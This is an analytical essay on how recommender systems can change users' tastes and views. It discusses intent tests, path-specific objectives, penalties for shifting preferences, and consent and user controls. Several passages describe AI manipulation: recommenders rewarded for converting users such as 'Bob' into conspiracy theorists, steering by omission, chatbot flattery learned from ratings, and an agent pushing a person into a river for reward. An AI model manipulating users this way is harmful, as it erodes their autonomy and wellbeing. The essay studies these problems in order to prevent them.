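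According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), lawyers might also attribute intent to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. Foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intent, but it may be the most useful of these for click-trained recommenders, because a company that has seen thousands of people regret the thriller can foresee that more will.

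*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention that doesn't depend on whether a machine has a mind. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

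In the history podcast example, with 100 further episodes, introducing the podcast is worth 0.56 clicks, of which 0.08 come from the first click and 0.48 from later ones. If the app were guaranteed the same later clicks even when it showed comedy, comedy would be worth 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 clicks, and the app would choose it instead. The app therefore intends the later listening. It also intends the listener's new interest in history, because Ward and colleagues count the steps an agent needs for an intended outcome as intended too. If the new interest also leads the listener to talk about history at dinner, the app does not intend that, because guaranteeing it would not change the app's choice.

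A myopic recommender might show the same podcast to a listener who was more likely to click on it, and the listener might change in exactly the same way, but the recommender would intend only the first click. Intent in this sense therefore depends on what the training rewards, and is a poor guide to how the listener fares.

In the running example in Ward and colleagues' paper, a user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. It can show what the user wants, or something addictive that the user will watch regardless. Both policies always get the user to watch and earn the maximum reward. Under the definition, the recommender intends the user to watch in either case. The policies differ in how they get the user to watch, which makes the first helpful and the second manipulative.

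They also give a version of the definition that a tester can apply without knowing the system's goals. The tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. In one experiment they discuss, an agent had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin, although that was the goal of the game. Similarly, a recommender rewarded for listening over 60 days may have learned only to favour a certain style of artwork.

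This version of the test agrees with the original definition if the system always finds the best response to a changed situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A ranking model often can't respond until engineers retrain it, and in that case it makes more sense to ask what training would have produced.

### Would training choose the same item if it changed nobody?

In the comments on Freitas-Groff's 2021 post, someone asked what would count as a current model doing something intentionally. The person who replied suggested setting that word aside and looking for the best explanation of why training had selected a particular model. For example, would training still select a model that showed people as much extreme political content if that content didn't make their views more predictable? The person replying guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks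 in the short term.

To test whether a model shows extreme content because doing so makes people predictable, researchers can repeat the training with simulated or real users who don't change. If training selects the same model, making people predictable doesn't explain why the model shows extreme content, even if it has that effect. If training selects a different model, the change in users is at least part of the explanation. The test is demanding because it needs a second round of training, but it is clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans build a similar comparison into their definition of exploiting user tampering.

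Introductions fail this test. If the history podcast didn't change the listener, they would click on it with probability 0.08 and would not return to the show, so the app would show comedy instead. The app chooses the podcast only because of the later clicks, which happen only because the listener has changed. The same reasoning applies to the chat show, the thriller and the political channel, so the test does not distinguish among the four.

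A harmful recommendation can also pass the test. If the political channel had a first-click probability of 0.35, it would beat comedy under myopic training, and the app would show it whether or not it made anyone more extreme. The channel would pass, but its followers would be no better off. Failing the test is evidence about why training selected a recommendation. To decide whether the recommendation is manipulative, we also need to know how it changes people and how that change affects them.

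A more selective version handles introductions better. It lets the listener learn what exists and what they like, and holds only their tastes and general outlook fixed. If the listener would have enjoyed the history podcast all along, the podcast keeps its full value of 0.56. If the political channel's later clicks all come from a change of outlook, the channel's value falls to 0.08 and the app drops it.

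### Whether the route makes the difference

This version of the test assumes that it matters how an influence works. The history podcast produces later clicks by giving listeners an option they can judge for themselves. If they try an episode, find it dull and go back to comedy, the app gains almost nothing. The political channel, as described, produces later clicks by changing how the person judges.

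Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned a similar idea into a training method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Their examples include political beliefs and preferences. The method gives a system no credit for results it gets by changing the delicate part. It scores an action by the reward that would follow if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, while everything else responded to the action being scored.

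Suppose the default is to show comedy, and that only the listener's tastes are delicate. With their October tastes, they would continue from one history episode to the next with probability 0.8. Exposure to the podcast would raise this to 0.9. Ordinary long-horizon training values the introduction at 0.56 clicks. The path-specific method holds the probability at 0.8, which gives

$$0.08\left[1+(0.8-0.3)\,\frac{1-0.8^{100}}{1-0.8}\right]\approx 0.28$$

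That is slightly less than comedy's 0.30, so the app would not introduce the podcast. If the listener would have continued with probability 0.9 from the start, introducing the podcast would still be worth 0.56. The method thus removes the reward for forming tastes, even those the listener might well have been glad to acquire, but keeps the reward for finding a show that already suits someone.

A system trained this way can still change the delicate part as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is therefore safe only if accidental influences seldom do harm, an assumption they call stability.

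Experiments cannot generally identify these effects beyond a single step, so a company would need a causal model it trusted. For the podcast, that model would have to separate the effect of what the listener learns in each episode from the effect of mere exposure.

The designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If all beliefs are delicate, then so is the belief that a certain podcast exists, and introductions get no credit for anything that follows the first click. If only tastes and political views count, the method misses the thriller. Its listeners may keep clicking because they want to know who did it, without coming to enjoy thrillers more or see the world differently, and the app still gets credit for those clicks. To prevent this, the designers would have to treat that craving as delicate too, or measure regret directly.

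The way a recommendation influences people explains the difference between the history podcast and the political channel reasonably well, but it doesn't settle every case. This test also gives the app's motive less weight than Klenk does. The chat show and the history podcast influence people in the same way, and a listener who enjoys the chat show has little to complain about merely because the app chose it for its length.

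### Steering people by what they never hear about

Even if the listener judges each introduction for themselves, the app decides which ones they get. Suppose the listener values their comedy show at 7 out of 10, and would value a 300-episode history podcast at 8 and a six-episode history series at 9. The app introduces only the 300-episode podcast, and the listener chooses it. The app gets this result just by leaving out the six-episode series, whereas a deceiver would have to persuade the listener that the series was worth less than 8.

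Several of the works above treat choosing what people see as a form of power. Brown calls it a social power because attention is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that even purely informative nudges could manipulate people through the choice of which information to give. Carroll and colleagues go further, arguing that a recommender could exert coercive power by hiding options from a person who relies on it to find them.

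Leaving things out works better than lying in one respect, because it gives the listener no false belief to correct. If the app claimed that the six-part series was dull, the listener could play an episode and find out otherwise. If the app never mentions the series, the listener has to learn of it some other way, such as from a friend or a search, and in Spotify's test people seldom found the recommended shows by themselves.

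Omission is also weaker than deception. A lie can make someone choose a show they will enjoy less than what they already have. An introduction can't do this for long if the listener's tastes stay fixed and they judge new shows accurately after trying them, because they will return to comedy if the new show gives them less than 7. The app can therefore steer them only among shows they prefer to comedy. They may end up with a show that gives them 8 instead of 9, but they are still better off than they were at 7.

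That limit is somewhat reassuring for entertainment but much less so for politics. Suppose two news channels are equally accurate and enjoyable, but one reports mostly on crimes by immigrants and the other mostly on crimes against them. An app that introduces only one of them can give a listener a distorted picture of the country even if every report is true. The listener reasons sensibly from what they have heard but mistakes it for a fair sample. They could correct for the selection if they knew about it, so the influence depends on the selection being hidden, even though the listener can see each introduction. It resembles giving someone the truthful warnings about plane crashes over the course of a year.

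Steering people by selectively introducing entertainment may still not count as manipulation under every definition. Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and corrupts the way they decide. Selective introduction changes which options people consider, without removing any, and leaves the way they decide alone. This is a reason to judge the steering by its effects on people, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

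A company has to leave out nearly everything, since a banner has room for one show and the catalogue has tens of thousands, but it is still responsible for the rule it uses to select. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train but isn't thereby entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

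In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that recommenders often steer users without anyone intending it, by showing them a narrow selection of content that makes them more predictable. They add that one then can't know whether a system is serving its users well or has changed their preferences so that it appears to. With introductions, a third possibility is that the system may be serving people fairly well, but from a selection that suits the company, as when our listener gets the 8 and never hears of the 9.

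An auditor could not detect steering from a single recommendation. They would have to compare the shows the app introduced with shows it passed over that the listener would probably have enjoyed as much. If the introduced shows were consistently longer, or leaned to one political side, the app would be steering listeners, even if they were pleased with every show they tried. Listeners could not make this comparison themselves because they never see the list of shows the app passed over.

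## Which preferences to judge a change by

To judge the app by its effects on people, we need a view of which effects are good, and the listener's own view has changed. In October they would have chosen comedy over medieval history, but in January they choose history. Anyone judging the app by the listener's preferences has to decide whether to use the October preference or the January one.

A baseline is the set of preferences used to measure or judge a preference shift. The five main candidates are what the user wanted at the start, what they want afterwards, what they would have come to want if recommendations had been random, what they would want if they knew everything on offer, and what they want their own tastes to become. The table applies these baselines to a history podcast the listener would have enjoyed all along, free jazz that they dislike for the first month and love by the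 sixth, and a political channel that changes its followers' outlook.

| Baseline | History podcast | Free jazz | Political channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Later preferences | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Preferences under random recommendations | Loss, because they would almost never have found it | Loss | Loss |
| Preferences of someone who knows everything on offer | Gain | Unclear, because knowing about jazz differs from having learned to like it | Loss, if the new outlook depends on false or one-sided claims |
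| Preferences about one's own tastes | Gain, if they like finding new subjects | Gain, if they wanted to like jazz | Loss, if they did not want to become more partisan |

Each of the first three baselines gives the same result for all three cases, so none of them can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one.

### October's preferences and January's

In the earlier example, the listener rates their comedy show 7 out of 10. They expect the history podcast to be a 5 based on its title, but they would enjoy it at 9. Each evening they later spend on the podcast instead of the comedy show is therefore a loss of 2 by their October expectations and a gain of 2 by their January ones. How much they would enjoy the podcast never changed, so judging by actual enjoyment would give the same answer in both months. But in October nobody can observe how much the listener would enjoy the podcast,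 because they haven't tried it. In practice, initial preferences therefore mean choices or expectations, and a welcome discovery looks like a loss.

Dean and Morgenstern propose keeping preferences stationary as a design goal, to discourage manipulation. They reward the recommender at each step by

$$r_t=p_t^\top p_0$$

where $p_0$ and $p_t$ are lists of length 1 that describe the user's tastes at the start and now. If the listener's tastes for comedy and history go from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the reward falls from 1 to 0.8, however pleased they are with the change.

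Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight objectives for a system whose users can change. They describe the user at step *t* by a "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which covers beliefs and moods as well as tastes. Write $R_\theta(t)$ for how a person in state θ would rate what happens at step *t*. Three of the objectives differ only in whose ratings they add up:

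$$\text{initial: }\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)\qquad\text{current: }\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)\qquad\text{final: }\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He would at first rate this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each recommendation, it gains from converting him as long as it can make at least three recommendations, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Long-horizon training on clicks resembles this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If the system instead uses Bob's final ratings, it gains even with only one recommendation, because once converted he rates that recommendation at +100 in retrospect. Judging by final preferences therefore counts any change that the user comes to approve of as an improvement.

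The initial objective protects Bob only if he starts out normal. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the system will try to keep him one, and to change him back if his beliefs shift. An app that still used October's preferences would keep offering comedy to a listener who had since discovered history through a friend.

Optimising for initial preferences can even create a reason to change them. In a case that Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that acted on his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

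Changing the story in such an example can reverse a reader's verdict even when the ratings stay the same. If Bob's rating had gone from −100 to +100 for free jazz instead of conspiracy theories, the change might be welcome. A rule that uses only the ratings can't give the right answer in both cases, so designers need information about what changed or how it changed.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

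Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) combined several baselines instead of choosing one. They tested this on simulated users, representing each user's preferences *u* and each item *x* as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is $u^\top x$, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

At each step, the recommender offers a mixture of content *s*, called a slate, and the user picks an item with probability

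$$P(x\mid s,u)\;\propto\;P(s=x)\,e^{\beta u^\top x}$$

Here $P(s=x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and β sets how reliably the user picks what they value. On an evenly mixed slate, a user with β = 4 is about 55 times as likely to pick an item that matches their tastes as one at right angles to them. With β = 1, they are only 2.7 times as likely.

The simulated users expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the present one, and they tend to drift towards preferences that such slates would satisfy. This is taste formation rather than a change in awareness, because the users already have a preference about every item.

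A real recommender cannot observe *u*. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to infer it from simulated users' choices, using the rule above for how people choose. The network could then predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had yet used.

To measure whether a shift was worrying, they compared it with one they considered safe:

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

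Here π is the recommender, $x_t^\pi$ is the item the user picks at step *t*, and $u_t^\pi$ is the user's preferences at that step. The formula measures how much less the picked items would be worth to someone with the safe preferences than to the user. For the podcast listener, whose rating rose from an expected 5 to 9, the distance from initial preferences grows by 4 every evening.

Carroll and colleagues used two sets of safe preferences. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was meant to be the preferences of an "omniscient" user, who could look through all the content and fully control how their own preferences developed. No data on such users exist, so the researchers substituted the preferences a user would develop under random recommendations.

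They then subtracted both distances from the engagement that the recommender was trained to raise. Write $r^{\text{now}}$, $r^{\text{initial}}$ and $r^{\text{random}}$ for the value of the chosen item by each set of preferences. With penalty weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the objective at each step is

$$r^{\text{now}}-w_1(r^{\text{now}}-r^{\text{initial}})-w_2(r^{\text{now}}-r^{\text{random}})$$

which rearranges to

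$$(1-w_1-w_2)\,r^{\text{now}}+w_1\,r^{\text{initial}}+w_2\,r^{\text{random}}$$

The penalised recommender therefore optimises for three versions of the user's preferences at once. In the experiments all three counted equally, which corresponds to setting both penalty weights to one third. The table shows the average total value per user, measured by each baseline.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
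|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than myopic training, but the value of users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, was slightly negative. The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the value by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. The penalised version has the highest sum, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum.

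The penalised long-horizon recommender also scored higher by initial preferences (6.21) than by current ones (5.28). Its users' preferences had changed anyway, and it kept serving the old ones. The distance formula gives a negative value in this case, so the recommender received extra reward for serving outdated preferences.

Carroll and colleagues largely built the harmful shift into this experiment. They started users near 130° on the circle and made them choose more reliably around 80° and, especially, around 270°. Reliable choosers produce more engagement, so a recommender gains by moving users towards either point. Under random recommendations users mostly drifted towards 80°, while the unpenalised recommenders pushed them towards 270°. The researchers say they chose a set-up in which long-horizon training would lead a recommender to act on its incentive to shift preferences. The results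 are therefore evidence that the penalty can counter such an incentive, but not that real users have points like these where they choose more reliably.

The paper also mentions that some preferences may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, as with a large back catalogue. But the simulation had equal amounts of every kind of content, so it tested Russell's concern about predictable users, not the incentive to introduce people to long podcasts.

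The neural network's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too favourable to the unpenalised one. Its estimated value by initial preferences was 1.28, but its true value was −0.08. A company using the method might correctly prefer the penalised recommender but underestimate how bad the other one was.

### Random recommendations are a poor stand-in for knowing everything

In the simulation, a random slate contained every kind of content in equal shares, so users could pick whatever they liked, which is fairly close to having access to everything. A random banner on an audio app gives far less access. If the app has 30,000 shows and displays a random one each day, the listener has a 0.2% chance of seeing the history podcast within 60 days. With 20 random slots a day, the chance is still only about 4%. The random baseline therefore describes someone who has never heard of the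 podcast, although it is meant to stand in for the preferences of someone who knows all about it.

Replacing the preferences a listener would have had under random recommendations with those they would have if they knew how much they would enjoy every show can change whether the app introduces them to something unfamiliar. With equal weights, an evening of history scores 9 by the listener's current preferences, 5 by their initial ones and 5 by those they would have had under random recommendations, for a total of 19. Comedy scores 7 by each, for a total of 21, so the penalised app chooses comedy. With the informed preferences in place of the random ones, history would score 9 + 5 + 9 = 23, and the app would choose it instead.

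In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, readers' preferences drifted even when the system picked articles at random, because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. A random feed thus also influences preferences, and it isn't obvious why the ones it produces should count more than others when we judge a change.

The all-knowing baseline is better for detecting steering by omission. In the example, the app recommended a podcast worth 8 to the listener but never mentioned the series worth 9, which a listener who knew about both would have chosen. A company can't observe an all-knowing listener, but it could estimate some of that listener's choices by giving a sample of real listeners accurate descriptions of shows the app hadn't recommended.

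It is less clear what the all-knowing listener should know about free jazz. If they know that every record exists and exactly how each would sound to them tonight, they would avoid free jazz in the first month. If they have also lived with it for half a year, they would choose it, but then the baseline already includes the change it was supposed to judge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the same limit. A system could aim at informed preferences, including what people would want if they thought harder about their values, but this leaves open how to help someone whose informed preferences change.

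### Wanting to like something

In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a puzzle about changing one's own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person has not really changed. If they don't, it is hard to see how the person brought about the change. Callard answers that people can work towards a value they only partly understand, which she calls aspiration. Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music despite having had little interest in it.

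In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that learning to value something new can't be explained as satisfying values one already has. If she is right, neither October's preferences nor an informed version of them can fully explain why the jazz beginner should persevere. Later preferences aren't enough to judge the change by either, because a convert to the political channel also approves of the outcome. Unlike the convert, the beginner was trying to change and could have given up. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, the book in which Callard develops this view, other accounts treat such a change as a single decision whose consequences then follow on their own.

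The podcast listener could not aspire to like the show in October, because they had not heard of it. By the tenth episode they might, if they realised that the presenter found a succession dispute thrilling and they couldn't yet see why. Participants in the Spotify and Delft music studies came closer to aspiration, since they had chosen an unfamiliar genre to explore. Callard's account is probably unnecessary for most introductions, because people continue with a show that they enjoy from the start. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it.

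Aspiration does suggest checking whether a recommender leaves people room to reconsider. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, since teachers, families, markets and stories all shape what people aspire to. It warns that AI could turn a slow, revisable process into a fast one, so that a future seems to be a person's own choice before they understand what they would give up for it. A podcast matters much less than the major decisions the paper discusses, but an app that autoplays forty episodes in a fortnight gives the listener fewer occasions to ask whether they still like the show.

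Ashton and Franklin propose a more general standard, meta-preferences, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may like a film and be glad to like it, or like it as a guilty pleasure and wish they didn't. They may also dislike exercise and wish they liked it. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on the food. A recommender that kept this author's tastes stable would work against that wish.

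People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Ashton and Franklin think most people welcome change through knowledge and experience but reject manipulation, even when they can see how it works. They argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, because it shows which shifts the recommender caused but not whether the user minds them.

This standard is difficult to apply before an introduction. In October the listener had no view on whether to become interested in medieval history, though they may have had general wishes, such as to learn more or to spend less time on the app. These wishes can conflict with each other and with ordinary preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a vague feeling that one ought to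 listen to less comedy is a poor reason for the app to remove it.

Ashton and Franklin regard meta-preferences as more stable than preferences, but acknowledge that a recommender could try to change them too. The political channel might well have this effect, since its followers may come to be proud of their new outlook and pity their former selves. The wishes they had about their future views before they found the channel are better evidence than what they say about it now.

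### Penalties that spare some introductions

A penalty doesn't have to block every introduction. Suppose the app gives current preferences a weight of 1, and initial preferences and those under random recommendations a weight of ν each. An evening of history then scores 9 + 10ν and comedy scores 7 + 14ν, so history scores higher if ν is below 0.5. Suppose also that the listener would have rated the political channel at 2 in October, and that its followers rate it at 9. The channel scores 9 + 4ν, so it beats comedy only if ν is below 0.2. A value of ν between 0.2 and 0.5 would therefore allow the history podcast but block the political channel. Carroll and colleagues' experiments used the equivalent of ν = 1, which blocks both.

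This works only because the listener expected the podcast to be mediocre and the channel to be awful. The penalty would also block free jazz that the listener would have rated 2 in October, even if they later loved it. The penalty depends on how wrong the listener's expectations were, which is a poor guide to whether the change is good for them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, which they call unambiguous desirability. A system may influence people only if every version of the person that it could produce would rather have the system than not:

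$$EU_\theta(\text{system})\ge EU_\theta(\text{no system})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Among the systems that pass, they choose one that can't be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. The rule blocks Bob's conversion, since the original Bob objects. It also blocks the history podcast, because the October listener expects 5 from it and 7 from comedy. In many settings, the only system that passes is one that does nothing.

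The podcast would pass if its title had led the listener to expect 7.5, because the listener would then prefer it to comedy in both October and January. An app could make more introductions acceptable under this rule by describing shows accurately enough for people to see in advance what they would enjoy. It would still have to give up introducing people to acquired tastes, because no description can make those appealing at the start.

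### Removing the reward for change

When designers treat tastes as "delicate", meaning that the app should have no incentive to change them, Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method rewards the app for finding a show that suits the listener's existing tastes but not for creating a new taste.

One of their experiments shows how an agent responds to a change it did not try to cause. The agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and gets 1, but it takes the short path if the person has already fallen in by accident. Similarly, an app trained by this method would offer more history to a listener who had developed a taste for it elsewhere, unlike a recommender that keeps relying on the listener's tastes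 from October.

They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. It slowed the drift in readers' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, whether the default was a random recommender, an assumed natural drift or the readers' present tastes. Preferences still drifted, because accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly. Environment swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

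A simpler proposal freezes a model of the user's original opinions and rewards the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that whether this removes the incentive to change those opinions depends on where the model came from. Suppose the app trains it on logs in which thousands of people tried a political show and then played forty more episodes. The model may predict forty more clicks for a listener who has never heard the show, even though those clicks depend on the show changing the listener's opinions, which the frozen model was supposed to leave out. The app also gets no credit for telling a listener about the history podcast if the listener didn't know it existed when the model was frozen.

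Myopic training also removes the reward for introducing people to unfamiliar content they would welcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that some kinds of bad influence are rewarded only over a short horizon. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so myopic training encourages it more than long-horizon training does.

### Asking people

An app could ask listeners after two months whether they are glad they found a show. Their answers distinguish the history podcast from the thriller, which engagement data can't do because people can keep choosing things they don't want, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue. This test doesn't flag most welcome introductions, including acquired tastes. But it also fails to flag the political channel, because its followers will say they are glad they found it.

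The answers are safer as a check than as a training target. Training a recommender to maximise later approval, the final objective in Bob's case, rewards it for changing people so that they approve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that flattery by chatbots may arise in a similar way, since chatbots are trained on ratings that people give after seeing their replies.

A company could strengthen the check by also asking similar listeners who never received the introduction. It would describe how the habits and views of those who did receive it had changed, and ask whether they would want the same change. If both groups approve, the change has the support of people who have changed and people who haven't, much as unambiguous desirability requires. This should work well for a habit of listening to history. Answers about the political channel would probably be more divided, and people who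 had left the app because of it would be hard to reach.

Ashton and Franklin recommend getting users' consent before changing their preferences. If a recommender can predict how an item will affect someone's preferences, it can display a prompt asking whether they are comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The thriller's banner might say that most people finish it within a week and that many wish they hadn't started. Asking for consent to recommend the history podcast would already introduce the listener to it, but this does little harm because the listener can decline. Ashton and Franklin also suggest showing people the preferences the system has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, so that they can correct them. Both ideas need better predictions about individual users than any yet tested on real people.

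### Letting users set how much is unfamiliar

Another remedy is to let users set how adventurous their recommendations are. The Spotify genre study did this with its slider. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender with an exploration mode that fills about two-thirds of each list with films from groups the user seldom watches. A language model then simulated 300 users and chose between lists with the mode on and off.

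When the simulated users had 50 films in their history, 72.7% preferred the exploratory list if it had five films, and 60.8% if it had ten. When they had only ten films in their history, the figures were 48.3% and 37.7%. These results are weak evidence about real viewers, because no simulated user set the control and the language model was mostly choosing between two irrelevant lists. Only 1% to 3% of lists of either kind contained a film that the real person behind the profile had rated highly, compared with 65% to 80% for a standard method.

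*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* also found that more novelty stopped helping sooner for people with short histories. The study used records from 6,040 MovieLens users and 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It measured benefit mainly by whether a recommended list contained the item the user chose next. As one common type of recommender produced more varied lists, this measure fell steadily on Last.fm and mostly levelled off on MovieLens.

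But these people never saw the lists. A list of unfamiliar music will seldom contain the track someone played next, even if they would have loved everything on it. The study therefore shows that exploratory lists are worse at predicting existing habits, but not how much novelty people would tolerate. Alves's experiment with the book app is better evidence of a limit, because steering real readers outside their preferences could lower their satisfaction.

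Without a control, users have to steer the recommender by refusing items, which can be hard work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start an item but continue on impulse. In one example, a person wants calm music for work but gets drawn into a favourite singer's songs. If the singer holds their attention for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, a recommender that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer's songs unless the person refuses them more than two-thirds of the time. Above that rate, the songs average less than 10 minutes of listening per offer.

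Each time users refuse a recommendation, they miss something they would have enjoyed a little, so steering the recommendations this way benefits only people who look far enough ahead. Everyone else gets the recommendations that suit the algorithm. In the model, a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead people need to look. A "less like this" button on the thriller could have the same effect, provided that the app lets it outweigh the hours already spent listening.

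If listeners can control how much unfamiliar content they get, those who turn it up will still get introductions they welcome, but the control doesn't affect which unfamiliar shows the app picks. A listener who asks for more unfamiliar shows could still get a 900-episode chat show every time. Listeners would have more say if they could also ask for short series or name a subject they want to become interested in.
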